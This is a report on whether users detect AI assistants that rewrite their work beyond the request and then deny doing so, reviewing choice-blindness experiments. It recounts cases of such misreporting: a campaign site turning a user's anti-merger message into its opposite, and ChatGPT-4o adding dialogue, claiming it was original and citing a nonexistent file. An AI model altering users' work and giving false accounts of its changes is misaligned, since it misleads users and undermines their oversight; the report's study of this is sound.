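# Do users notice when an AI replaces their work with its own and says it has not?

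## What counts as substitution, and what noticing it takes

People often give AI assistants routine work on things they have already written, such as moving a passage into a template, formatting a report, correcting spelling or tidying code. Substitution happens when the assistant replaces part of the user's work with its own beyond what the user asked for. A false report is a statement by the assistant about what it did that the record contradicts. When both happen, the user receives altered work with an assurance that it is unaltered. How often people notice is an empirical question, and psychologists began studying similar questions well before AI assistants existed.

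A case drew public attention in September 2026. In *I Typed 'Block the Merger.' AI Revised it to 'Drop Your Opposition.'* (2026), Rachel Antell, an archival producer for documentaries, described visiting the website of Neighbors for Strong Communities. The group was texting Californians, urging them to press Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, to settle a lawsuit against Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery, and its site offered help with writing to Bonta. Antell entered a 14-word message thanking Bonta for "working to BLOCK THE MERGER" and for protecting media jobs, and took a screenshot. The site displayed a notice that it was "using what you shared" to prepare a personalized message. Moments later, a draft appeared in Antell's email account, signed with Antell's name, email address and ZIP code. The draft recalled a time when steady work had seemed impossible to find, which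 Antell had never mentioned, and ended by urging Bonta to drop the opposition to the merger.

This substitution was about as easy to notice as any could be. The original was a single sentence, written minutes earlier and saved as an image, the new text meant the opposite, and the site let people review a message before sending it. Antell was also wary from the start. In a follow-up in The Contrarian, Tanner Kelly, the group's spokesperson, conceded that the episode "uncovered something that should not have happened" but said that Antell had knowingly sent a contrary answer to see how the system would react. Antell agreed that the nature of the campaign had been clear from the start. Kelly said that thousands of people had taken part, and Antell found no sign that the group had told any of them to check their letters. We therefore know that one person noticed, but not how many others had their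 text replaced.

In an undated post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT inserted false content + invented source during editing task*, a user describes asking ChatGPT-4o, a model now several generations old, to insert some reflections into a structured text around a handshake between characters. The model added a line of dialogue and replied that the line had already been in the document. When the user challenged this, it cited a reference file that did not exist. It took more questioning before its replies acknowledged that both the line and the file were invented. The post shows the full pattern, including the denial, but it is one person's account. The user suggests that a phrase in the prompt set off a stock completion, which is a guess.

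### Changes requested, unmentioned and denied

Suppose a user gives an assistant a report of 20 paragraphs and asks it to correct the spelling and apply a house format. Paragraph four comes back rewritten. Three quite different things may have happened:

- The user had also asked for a tighter paragraph four. The change was part of the job, so there is no substitution, however poor the new paragraph may be.
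- The user had asked for nothing of the kind, and the assistant's reply says only that the report is ready. This is substitution that the assistant leaves unmentioned.
- The user had asked for nothing of the kind, and the reply states that only spelling and formatting have changed. This is substitution with a false report.

This report is about changes that an assistant makes to a user's work but denies making. Unmentioned changes are also relevant, because a denied change differs from an unmentioned one only in the denial. Unmentioned changes do occur. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) gives examples of models that were prompted to edit essays for grammar and also changed the claims the essays made.

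Some cases are harder to classify than the list suggests, because a request to "improve this" permits many kinds of change. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had people write paragraphs of political opinion, passed some of these to AI models, and asked separate readers to judge the writer from each version. Even when a model had the writer's full paragraph, readers' impressions of the writer moved by an average of 6.0 points on a 100-point scale if the instruction was to "improve" it, and by 4.8 if it was to "rewrite" it. The writers asked for better prose, and some of them would have objected to seeming more extreme. Antell's case is also hard to classify, since the site offered to prepare a message, not to copy one, and its notice stopped short of a flat denial, but no reasonable reading of the request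 covers a reversal.

A "false report" here is one that doesn't match the record, whether or not the AI had anything like an intention to deceive. For example, a statement that the wording is unchanged is false if the wording has changed.

### Five steps to noticing

Before a substitution comes to light, the user has to get through all of the following:

1. The user reads the returned work.
2. The user has the original, or remembers it well.
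3. The user compares the two.
4. On meeting a mismatch, the user suspects the assistant and not their own memory.
5. The user objects.

When a user says nothing, an observer cannot tell which step failed. The user may never have read the paragraph, or may have read it, spotted the change and not objected.

People are bad at spotting AI changes when they can't see the original. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) tested readers who had never seen the original posts, and their success at picking out the altered ones was near chance. It varied with the model used but not with how far a post had moved from its original, which suggests that readers were reacting to a style. They also had the advantage of knowing that authorship was in question, which people scrolling through a feed don't have.

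A writer checking their own text is better placed than those readers because they have at least a memory of it. Whether that is enough depends on source monitoring, the mental process of judging where a memory, idea or sentence came from. Someone can remember a sentence well and still be wrong about who wrote it, because memory for an item can be accurate when memory for its source (source memory) is not. In cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism, a person mistakes someone else's idea for their own.

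Comparing two versions by eye is slow, but a program can instantly produce a diff, which is a list of the differences between them. A change report is the assistant's own account, in ordinary language, of what it changed. It can be wrong in ways a diff cannot, because a diff is computed from the versions themselves. A diff helps only if someone kept the original and someone reads the list. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) describes several ways an AI's choices can escape attention when an interface offers no such help: the interface may hide them, they may be visible but hard to spot, or they may look like the plain truth rather than choices. The choices in a fluent, finished paragraph fit the last description fairly well.

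Most of the evidence on suspicion comes from experiments on choice blindness, which is people's failure to notice that a choice or answer presented as their own is not the one they gave. An experimenter asks someone to choose between two things, secretly presents the rejected one as the chosen one, and asks for reasons. Many people explain the choice they did not make. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that in the first such experiment, which used photographs of faces, 87% of the swaps drew no comment at the time.

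Some of these people had noticed that something was wrong. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) separate an early phase, in which a person encodes the choice and detects the mismatch, from a later one, in which they work out its cause and decide whether to speak. The researchers asked participants who had reported only some of the swaps why they had kept quiet about the others, and 11 of 13 said they thought they had pressed the wrong key.

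Trust in whoever runs the task shifts that judgment. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025), 77 students chose between faces in 15 pairs on a computer, which swapped the chosen face in three of the trials. Midway, a fake Windows error stopped the program, and an actor playing the researcher came in to fix it, either confidently or while admitting to lacking the skills. On the next swap, 11% of students who had met the competent researcher reported the change, compared with 44% of those who had met the incompetent one. In a control group that saw no error screen, 13% reported it, so people seem to trust the researcher by default. By the last swap, the groups no longer differed significantly.

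An assistant's false report interferes with this fourth step. The user half remembers a different sentence, the assistant says nothing has changed, and the easiest explanation is that the user misremembered. This would fit a mechanism suggested by Marchant and colleagues, in which a mismatch sets off a noisy internal error signal, the person speaks up only if the signal passes a threshold, and confidence in the other party raises that threshold. Their experiments varied confidence, not explicit denials, so applying the result to an assistant's assurance is a modest inference. The assurance probably interferes with earlier steps too, because a user who believes nothing changed has little reason to read closely or compare. A user who kept a copy of the original can check it instead of weighing their memory against the assistant's word.

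Suspicion alone is not enough for people to notice a substitution either. In the online experiment reported in *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*, people told to look out for false feedback still mistook outcomes they had not chosen for ones they had. The instruction gave them a reason to suspect a swap but could not improve their memory of the choice.

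Noticing a change is also different from objecting to it. People may leave a text alone because they accept it or because they overlooked a change, and a count of corrections doesn't distinguish the two. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, 1,501 writers were asked to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and they changed it in only 23% of cases, mostly in small ways. In a second study, pop-up warnings, such as one that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, had no reliable effect on how often people edited. The unedited 77% should not be counted as failures to notice, because the writers knew that the paragraph came from an AI, and in 63% of cases they preferred it to the one they had written.

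### Why a detection rate needs a false alarm rate

The detection rate is the share of substitutions that a person notices and reports. The false alarm rate is the share of unchanged items that the person reports as changed. If the assistant altered five paragraphs of the 20-paragraph report described earlier, one reader might check with some care, while another, who distrusts AI in general, might flag 16 paragraphs more or less at random. On average, those 16 would include four of the five altered paragraphs and 12 of the 15 others.

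| Reader | Altered paragraphs flagged (of 5) | Unchanged paragraphs flagged (of 15) | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 1 | 80% | 7% |
| Distrustful | 4 | 12 | 80% | 80% |

Both readers have the same detection rate, but the distrustful reader cannot tell altered paragraphs from unaltered ones at all. Someone who flagged every paragraph would score 100% without any ability to spot alterations. Psychologists often combine the detection rate and the false-alarm rate in a measure called d-prime. They convert each rate to a position on the standard normal curve and subtract the false-alarm value from the detection value. The result is 0.84 − (−1.50), or about 2.3, for the careful reader and zero for the distrustful one.

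Detection rates from real studies also need to be read alongside false-alarm rates. After their sessions, Grassi and colleagues asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing every pair. With colour photographs, participants identified 84% of the swapped pairs and wrongly picked 3% of the others. With black-and-white faces, the figures were 44% and 9%. The 44% alone could reflect luck or a readiness to say yes, but the 9% false-alarm rate rules that out. Suspicion can raise both rates. In a larger online experiment by Marchant and colleagues, a welcome message that made the researchers sound inexperienced raised detection of the first swap, and also raised false alarms over the whole session from 2.4% to 3.9%.

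The frequency of substitution also matters. If five of 1,000 paragraphs have been altered, the careful reader, at the same two rates, will flag four of those five and about 66 that nobody touched. Most of the reader's suspicions will be wrong, so the assistant will usually be right when it replies that it didn't change a flagged paragraph.

### Two views of the evidence

One view is that users mostly miss substitutions. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked people to choose between pairs of AI-written responses, then showed them the response they had rejected, under a heading that labelled it their selection and without the other response for comparison. They caught 9% of 200 swaps. Another view is that people notice more than they say. In the photograph experiment by Grassi and colleagues, participants reported 56% of the swaps as they happened (concurrent detection) but identified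 84% when asked afterwards (retrospective detection). Their pupils widened even at swaps they had not reported, a sign of covert detection.

The two differ on four questions. The first is whether the results carry over to a report someone spent a week writing, which is not obvious because both sets concern quick choices between things the participants had not made themselves. Much also depends on the second, whether people remember the wording of such a text or only the gist and a vague sense of having written it. The third is how often assistants substitute their own work and misreport it, which determines how much weight a user's suspicion deserves. The fourth is whether diffs help. Someone reading a diff hardly needs to remember the original, but users who skip it still have to rely on memory and the assistant's word.

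## The case that users mostly do not notice

Those who expect users to miss most substitutions doubt that people usually consult their memory of what they wrote or chose. They think people often infer their own opinions as they infer other people's, from what they have apparently said and done (self-perception). On this view, someone who sees an answer marked as their own concludes that they gave it, then finds reasons for it without any sense of making them up (confabulation).

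People are usually right to trust that a form or file shows what they put into it, because it nearly always does, and trusting it saves a lot of checking. But when an assistant replaces a user's work and presents the result as the user's own, the user sees it where their own work should be and has reason to believe it is theirs. The assistant's assurance that nothing has changed gives them another reason.

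### A card trick with faces

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick:

1. The experimenter held up the two photographs. Hidden behind them was a second card showing the face that the participant was about to reject.
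2. The participant pointed to the preferred face.
3. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the hidden card across the table, with a sleeve covering the photograph left behind.
4. The participant picked up the card, about two seconds after last seeing a face, and explained the choice.

Participants had two seconds, five seconds, or unlimited time to choose. They caught 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, excluding two people who saw how the trick worked. The researchers counted any sign that something seemed wrong as a catch. Even people with unlimited time and dissimilar faces caught no more than 27%. Overall, people were no better at catching swaps between dissimilar faces than between similar ones.

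The researchers then asked participants increasingly specific questions to find out whether they had noticed, explained the trick, and invited anyone who now claimed to have noticed something to pick out the swapped pictures. Together with the reports made at the time of the swaps, these later reports brought the total to at most 26%, including reports from people who also picked out pictures that had not been swapped.

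Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some participants praised features that only the swapped face had, as the self-perception account predicts. Others raised no objection even though they remembered something of their original choice. They gave reasons that could only apply to the face they had chosen, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman.

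Before explaining the trick, the researchers described such an experiment as a hypothetical, and 84% of the participants who had just missed every swap said they would have noticed. This matters for oversight, because a user who expects to notice changes has little reason to check for them. Johansson and colleagues thought most people would spot the swaps at once if told to look for them. The online experiment described earlier, which gave people that warning, gives less reason to expect this.

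### Reversed opinions

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested moral opinions because people may care little about which of two strangers' faces they prefer. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, while the others rated statements on issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic in order to fight crime and terrorism.

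Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued over versions with the opposite meaning. When participants folded the first page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the clipboard's back. When they turned back to that page, "forbidden" had become "permitted" beside their original rating. They then read three statements aloud, two of them reversed. The experimenter restated the position the rating now implied and asked them to explain it.

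Participants caught 34% of the reversals of principles and 49% of the reversals of topical issues as they happened. 69% accepted at least one of their two reversals, and 53% argued for the opposite of an original rating, in the unanimous judgment of three independent raters. The average undetected reversal moved the participant's position by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and people missed 31% of reversals even when they had chosen the most extreme rating. Those who described their moral convictions as strong noticed no more reversals than the rest, although politically active people noticed more on the topical issues.

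This is better evidence for the self-perception account than the results with faces. Participants had read the altered statements aloud, so a failure to read them cannot explain why they missed the change. Those who did notice said that they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and almost none suspected the form. A user who reacted this way to a rewritten paragraph would fix it and keep trusting the assistant.

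*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) looked at what happens after someone accepts a swapped answer. People at Lund University used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 political statements on a 100-point line. An experimenter then went over four of the answers with them, two of which the software had moved across the midpoint. All participants had to state the position shown, and half also had to give reasons for it. Objecting was easy, since the screen had a "change" button and the experimenter pointed it out to anyone who hesitated. Even so, the 140 participants corrected only 48% of the altered answers, and the 232 people in a second experiment corrected 50%.

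Participants rated the same statements again a few minutes later and about a week later. In the first experiment, when participants had accepted an altered answer, 73% of their new ratings minutes later fell on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original view, and 41% still did after a week. For unaltered answers, 12% did after a week. The second experiment gave similar results after a week, with 47% for accepted altered answers and 17% for unaltered ones. Across both experiments, ratings after a week had moved by about 10 points among people who had only acknowledged the altered answer and about 20 points among those who had argued for it.

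These figures probably exaggerate the effect somewhat, because people accepted alterations more often when they had been less sure of their answers, and such opinions may drift anyway. A safer comparison includes every altered answer, corrected or not, since the software chose at random which ones to alter. On that measure, the average shift relative to unaltered answers was about 12 or 13 points within minutes and between 5 and 7 after a week. That is still a lot for a single exposure with no attempt at persuasion. The evidence that arguing makes the shift larger is weaker, because the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant when the researchers counted all the altered answers.

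Strandberg and colleagues suggest that participants combined two records of their own opinion: their memory of the original answer and the answer they later saw. Someone who gave both equal weight would end up halfway between them, which is roughly where the ratings fell a few minutes later. *Depolarizing American voters* offers a similar account, in which people interpret their own survey responses and infer the reasons behind them.

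People's memories can also shift towards the altered version. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants who had accepted an altered answer later filled in a memory questionnaire, where 68% of their answers had moved towards the altered version and only 2% had changed in some other way. Ordinary forgetting would probably have scattered the answers more. A user who accepts a rewritten paragraph may days later remember the rewrite as the original, which makes late detection harder.

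### AI text presented as the reader's choice

Wu's experiment is the closest of these to everyday work with AI. Developers train language models partly on people's judgements of which of two responses is better, and Wu imitated that job. Fifty annotators, hired through the research platform Prolific, each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed only the response the annotator had supposedly chosen and asked for a written reason. Four of those ten pages showed the response the annotator had rejected.

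The annotators noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9% (95% confidence interval roughly 6% to 14%). Of the 50 annotators, 39 missed all four of their swaps, so the other 11 made all 18 detections.

One pair answered the question of why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The annotator chose a response explaining that the planet Venus shines like a bright star in the morning sky, that people had linked Venus with the Devil, and that the name may have carried over. The next page instead showed the rejected response, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky aside from the moon and the sun. The annotator praised this as "specific and accurate" and singled out the claim about brightness, which was not in the chosen response.

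Not every undetected swap looked like this. Wu had language models sort the 200 written reasons by where their content came from, without telling them which swaps the annotators had caught, and then had the results checked by hand:

- 18 (9%) stated that this was not the response the annotator had selected.
- 42 (21%) drew on the swapped response, as in the Lucifer case.
- 69 (34.5%) drew on the response the annotator had really chosen.
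- 71 (35.5%) were too vague to trace to either, such as "Good response. I like it".

Only the 42 are clear cases of people adopting and defending something they had rejected. Wu treats the 69 as a sign of implicit memory for the original choice, but these annotators may simply have had their reasons in mind already and typed them without reading the page. Neither explanation helps the user much, but the remedies differ. Reading the page might be enough for someone who skipped it to catch the next swap, but a person who read the text and took it for their own would need to see the original.

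In a questionnaire at the end, nine people who had objected to none of their swaps described the manipulation. They and the 11 who had caught at least one swap make up the 40% of annotators who showed some awareness. Wu argues that silent awareness, including the kind that other researchers infer from pupil size, makes no difference to the training data, because the wrong label stays either way. Similarly, if a user says nothing about a rewritten paragraph in a document, it goes out whether or not they noticed the change.

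### Whether caring about the choice helps

If people missed swaps because they didn't care about the outcome, raising the stakes should help them notice. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports two tests of this. In one, 87 German students aged 11 to 16 used a computer to choose between pairs of chairs, blackboards, T-shirts and other school items. The computer swapped their choice of chair. Some students believed that the headmaster would use their answers to decide what the school bought, while the rest saw the same items with no mention of their school. The first group noticed 11.1% of the swaps at the time, compared with 9.5% in the second.

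The gap is about one student. But each student saw only one swap, and the confidence intervals run from near zero to about 20% in both groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. More than half of each group also identified the swap afterwards, in a questionnaire that suggested the computer might have altered some of their choices. That is a far higher retrospective rate than in the face experiment.

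In the other test, an experimenter secretly swapped toys that 117 children aged 7 to 10 had picked. The children caught 57% of the swaps when they had been asked which toy they liked better, and 51% when they had been asked a factual question, such as which animal was faster. The difference was not statistically significant. At the end, each child was given an eraser they had not picked. Younger children objected more often if they had picked the other eraser because they liked it, but older children showed the opposite pattern. The researchers suspected that the school choices had not mattered enough to the adolescents, while the children had been excited about the toys. Caring about a choice may therefore help people notice a swap when the consequence is immediate, but this is a guess based on two quite different tasks.

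### How far the 9% depends on the set-up

Detection rates vary a great deal across the experiments with adults:

| Experiment | What the researchers swapped | People | Swaps caught at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | Preferred AI response | 50 | 9% |
| Johansson and colleagues | Preferred face | 120 | 13% |
| Hall and colleagues | View on a moral principle | 81 | 34% |
| Hall and colleagues | View on a topical moral issue | 79 | 49% |
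| Strandberg and colleagues, first experiment | Political opinion | 140 | 48% |
| Strandberg and colleagues, second experiment | Political opinion | 232 | 50% |

The lowest detection rates come from choices between things that participants had only just seen, which suggests that the unfamiliarity of Wu's texts lowered detection considerably. An annotator who reads two short responses once has little to remember and may hardly prefer one to the other. Wu's annotators agreed with the existing labels for the same pairs only 56.1% of the time, when about 50% would be expected by chance. Strength of preference also seems to matter. In the first experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, average confidence was 70 out of 100 for answers that people later corrected and 56 for those they didn't. Familiarity can't explain the whole gap, though, because the surveys also had people read the statements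 aloud or state their position to an experimenter.

Nobody in Wu's experiment had written the text, which probably lowered the detection rate too. Writing a paragraph means choosing its words and often rejecting others, which should leave more to remember than picking a response does. None of these experiments varied who wrote the text, so the size of the effect is unknown. The surveys come closer to testing people on their own work, because participants gave their own opinions, though in someone else's wording, and they still missed half or more of the reversals.

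The lack of a side-by-side view almost certainly also lowered the detection rate, perhaps more than anything else did. With both responses on the screen and the supposed choice marked, an annotator would only have had to notice that the wrong one was marked. Wu acknowledges that professional annotation platforms often keep both responses in view and that their detection rates may differ. People who use an assistant usually have their original somewhere, but if they don't open it, they are in much the same position as Wu's annotators.

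Other features of these experiments made the swaps easier to catch than a substitution in ordinary work would be. The researchers replaced the whole item or reversed its meaning, usually within seconds or minutes, and then asked participants to talk or write about it. A user who gets a 20-page report back the next day has no such prompt to think about the one paragraph that changed. The new paragraph will probably also keep the topic and some of the wording of the old one, so there is less of a mismatch to notice.

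Given the effect of trust that Marchant and colleagues found, users who have caught an assistant in a false report may check its work more closely than these participants did, and users who have always found it accurate may check it less closely.

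## The case that users notice more than they say

Researchers usually count a swap as missed when the participant says nothing about it. But they rarely tell participants that objecting is allowed, and someone who sees the wrong photograph may take it for a glitch, decide it isn't worth mentioning, or settle for the other picture. Sceptics of choice blindness think many of the reported misses are cases like these, and that many of the remaining participants hardly had a preference to begin with.

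### Surprise without a report

Grassi and colleagues designed two experiments to detect when people notice a switch but don't mention it. In the first, 41 people looked at 30 pairs of colour photographs for three seconds each and chose the one they thought had scored higher in a photography contest. After 16 of the choices, they saw one picture for five seconds and then explained aloud why they had picked it. In eight of those 16 cases, the picture was the one they had rejected. An eye-tracker measured their pupils before they spoke, because pupils widen when people are surprised. An experimenter sat in the room throughout, and nobody told participants to watch for errors.

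Eight people reported every swap, 23 reported some, and ten reported none. After the experimenters explained the trick, those ten picked out an average of 6.7 of their eight swapped pairs, about as many as everyone else, although the usual standard would count them as blind to the swaps. Overall, participants later identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported.

Being told about the swaps may have prompted some of these identifications. As Grassi and colleagues acknowledge, someone who remembers choosing one picture and explaining another may realize what happened only after learning that pictures were swapped. But the experimenters had asked participants whether they noticed anything special before revealing the swaps, and 30 of the 41 mentioned the changed pictures. One of the ten participants who never reported a swap had reacted to the first ones with "Huh? I did not choose that"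 and then given reasons for the choice anyway. Eight of the ten said they had justified the picture in front of them. A fluent explanation of a choice someone didn't make is therefore weak evidence that they were fooled.

The pupil measurements showed surprise at both reported and unreported swaps, which also suggests that people notice more than they say. Pupil size distinguished swapped from unaltered trials 65.5% of the time, but it could not predict which swaps people would report.

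The second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white faces like those in the original face study, gives the sceptics weaker support. Participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported. Poor memory for strangers' faces explains part of this, since they also failed to identify almost half of the swaps they had reported. Their pupils widened even for swaps they neither reported nor later identified. But the evidence that people notice swaps without reporting them is much stronger for memorable photographs than for faces like those that produced the famous 13%.

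People's pupils can also widen without their knowing why. *Observing and influencing preferences in real time* (Pärnamets, 2015) summarises an experiment in which 76 people chose between faces and could press a button to say that they had preferred the other one. They caught 59% of the swaps, and their pupils were wider for those than for the swaps they missed, which Pärnamets took as a sign that the two differ in kind. Grassi and colleagues reply that a later paper from the same group found wider pupils even for missed swaps than for unaltered trials. That group attributed the widening to mental effort, but it never tested which swaps people remembered afterwards, so its "missed" swaps may include many that people had noticed. This criticism is fair, but Grassi and colleagues had few people for some of their own comparisons, so their failure to find a difference between reported and unreported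 swaps doesn't show that there is none.

Both camps cite the same brain scans. Grassi and colleagues see activity in regions that respond to errors and surprise. In *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, Vogel (2024) links this activity to swaps that people detect, and proposes that an automatic monitor flags a mismatch, which the person then interprets by reasoning. *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* sketches a model in which people miss a swap when their belief that the feedback is reliable outweighs the warning signs. On this account, the body can register a mismatch that the person then reasons away, so the two camps partly disagree about what should count as noticing.

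### What produces silence

Grassi and colleagues list six factors behind apparent choice blindness. Three affect whether people have a firm enough memory of their choice to detect a swap:

1. The options are easy to tell apart and remember.
2. They are familiar, or matter to the person.
3. The person has time to decide and sees the outcome soon afterwards.

The other three can keep people quiet even if they remember their choice:

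4. The evidence for the altered choice is strong. After a good card trick, holding on to the memory means doubting one's eyes.
5. Objecting means contradicting the experimenter, or even accusing them of cheating.
6. There is an innocent explanation, such as pressing the wrong key, and the other option is acceptable anyway.

The contrast between photographs and faces supports the first factor. For the second, Grassi and colleagues cite an experiment in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands caught about 85% of swaps. They also tried to raise the stakes in their own photograph experiment by leading half the participants to believe that correct answers would improve their chances in a raffle for €50 vouchers, but these participants reported no more swaps than the others.

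The sixth factor involves weak preferences. One participant explained a swapped picture by saying the two had looked similar, "so I just selected one", and later identified that swap correctly. In both experiments, people were more likely to report a swap if they had been confident in their choice, but confidence made little or no difference to whether they could identify it afterwards. Many of those who were unsure seem to have noticed the swap but not reported it.

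### Accepting an answer without adopting it

If people really took altered answers for their own, the originals should be hard to recover. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic 20 faces seemed, from 1 to 10. Participants then saw the faces again with their ratings and typed reasons for ten of them, three of which the program had moved by three points. They caught 107 of the 264 altered ratings, or 41%. (The abstract gives 41% as the share they missed, but the results show that they missed 59%.)

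After some unrelated questionnaires, the researchers revealed that some ratings had changed, without saying which, and asked participants for their original ratings. Participants gave the altered rating only 2.7% of the time. They came within one point of their original rating 84.5% of the time, and those who had missed an alteration did not do significantly worse than those who had caught it.

This supports the sceptics less than it seems to. It shows that the altered rating had not replaced the original in people's memory, but also that they mostly failed to use that memory to catch the change. Some may have judged the faces afresh rather than remembered their ratings. The alteration also affected the recalled ratings, which were on average 0.53 points from the original for altered items and 0.27 for unaltered ones.

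The low adoption rate contrasts with *Self-delivered misinformation*, where most accepted alterations carried over into later answers. This may be because Sagana and colleagues warned participants about the alterations before testing their memory, while participants in the other experiment got no warning. That is only a guess, since the tasks also differed in other ways, but if it is right, a user who learns that something has changed may still be able to remember what they wrote.

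Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, looked for signs of doubt in people who raised no objection. Before Argentina's 2015 presidential run-off, visitors to a website marked how far they agreed with 12 political statements. They then saw four of their answers again, two of which the software had moved across the midpoint of the scale. They rated their confidence in each answer and said whether they wanted to change it. Among the 816 people who changed neither altered answer, 60% were less confident in those two than in the two genuine ones.

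The altered answers were always mild, which alone could have lowered confidence. But confidence averaged 74 out of 100 for the undetected alterations and 80 for genuine answers of similar strength. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection. A simpler explanation is that people who oppose a policy feel uneasy when they see themselves recorded as mildly in favour of it, even if they retain no memory of their original answer. A user might feel a similar unease when rereading a paragraph that argues something they don't believe.

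The altered answers did not shift voting intentions either. At the end, the researchers told participants that their answers put them closer to the candidate they opposed. On the website, 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of a control group whose answers were unaltered, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a face-to-face version with 56 people, none of those who had named a candidate switched. An earlier Swedish experiment with the same design had found shifts, and the Argentine race was highly polarised, so strong loyalties may explain the result better than the idea that participants noticed the changes but said nothing.

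Some effects of a swap also fade. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, had 32 people in Singapore choose between faces on a computer and rate each face a few minutes later. Participants still rated the faces they had chosen above those they had rejected, but the gap was 0.38 standard deviations after a swap, against 0.68 for pairs they chose between without seeing or explaining the result. About two weeks later, among the 25 who rated the faces again, the gap was 0.55 for swapped pairs and 0.54 for the others. But the political opinions that Strandberg and colleagues altered were still partly shifted after a week.

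### Staying quiet with software

Even people who fix an altered answer often don't report it as altered. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, 54 people watched a film of a kidnapping, marked how far they agreed with 20 statements about it, and then discussed their answers with an experimenter. The researchers had used stickers to alter three answers per person. Participants corrected 61% of the 161 altered answers, although 72% of participants missed at least one. Only three people said during the discussion that an answer was not theirs, and five more did so when asked afterwards. The others who made corrections blamed themselves, and one apologised for having been "sloppy". Most of their corrections were also imperfect, with 64% of the new marks falling on the altered side of the original. Counting only complaints would therefore suggest that people noticed far fewer of the changes than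 their corrections indicate.

Some reasons for this silence should matter less when the other party is software. Many people avoid telling an experimenter that the photograph is wrong because it implies that the experimenter made a mistake or played a trick. If politeness were the main cause of silence, people should object far more often when no experimenter is present. In the face-to-face version of the Argentine experiment, people caught 40% of the altered answers. On the website, with no interviewer and an explicit offer to change each answer, they caught 45% of 4,848 altered answers, and also changed about 7% of the genuine ones. The gain is small, though the comparison is rough because the two versions differed in their participants and in how they altered the answers.

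Remington, White and colleagues (2024), in *Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people*, tested the role of politeness in another way. They reasoned that autistic adults are less susceptible to social pressure from an experimenter, and found that 16 autistic and 21 non-autistic adults showed choice blindness at equivalent rates on a computer task. With groups this small, the study could have missed a sizeable difference. Together with the website result, though, the finding suggests that politeness explains only a small part of why people stay silent. People might be more reluctant to object to a warm, courteous assistant, but none of these experiments used one.

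Trust and self-doubt carry over more readily. People who see an unexpected result on a screen tend to think they pressed the wrong key, and a user with a long document can think of even more innocent explanations. A sentence that looks odd might come from an earlier draft, a colleague's edit or a late-night revision the user has forgotten. The assistant's false claim that it did not replace the user's work adds to this self-doubt.

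Nine of the ten people who reported nothing in the photograph experiment said instead that they thought the wrong pictures were part of it. The closest equivalent for a user is to assume that rewriting is just what the tool does. Someone who has often seen an assistant polish sentences may recognise that a sentence is new and not think it worth mentioning. This kind of silence, unlike silence out of politeness, could become more common as users gain experience.

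Objecting to software also takes effort. The user has to write another prompt, wait, check the new version and perhaps argue with a denial, while retyping the sentence might take ten seconds. If they retype it, they fix their document, but nobody else learns that the assistant changed it.

### Whether asking brings it out

Wu points out that when users notice the replacement but say nothing, the wrong label stays in place. The same problem affects any check that depends on users objecting. The sceptics can answer that staying silent and failing to notice need different remedies, because asking users what they noticed can prompt the silent ones to report it but can't help those who noticed nothing.

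Some results support the view that people notice more than they say. In the Singapore experiment, participants reported 17% of the swaps at the time, and 12 of the 32 people reported at least one. After a questionnaire asked whether they had noticed any problems with the task, 24 had mentioned a swap. When told that one of two groups had seen swapped faces, 26 said they were in that group. But everyone had seen swaps, so we can't tell how many would have said the same after a session without swaps, and Taya and colleagues warn that some of these answers may have been guesses. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *This is the person you selected*, describe a similar pattern in their earlier field study of eyewitnesses. At first, 68% of pedestrians did not report that the person presented as their choice from a line-up was someone else. After a questionnaire, 40% still showed no sign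 of having noticed.

These figures show how many people noticed something, which is less useful than knowing what they noticed. A user who says that the report "seems different" still has to find the changed paragraph. People who noticed one swap did not reliably notice others. In Singapore, seven of the 12 people who reported a swap missed a later one, and only one person reported all five. Asking about each item separately should help, but people on the Argentine website were asked this way and still let 55% of the altered answers stand. The online experiment with explicit instructions showed that a warning is not enough either. Questions seem to work best when people have a clear memory to rely on, as they did with the colour photographs. The questions also have to come before the user sends the document, so a questionnaire at the end of a session would be too late.

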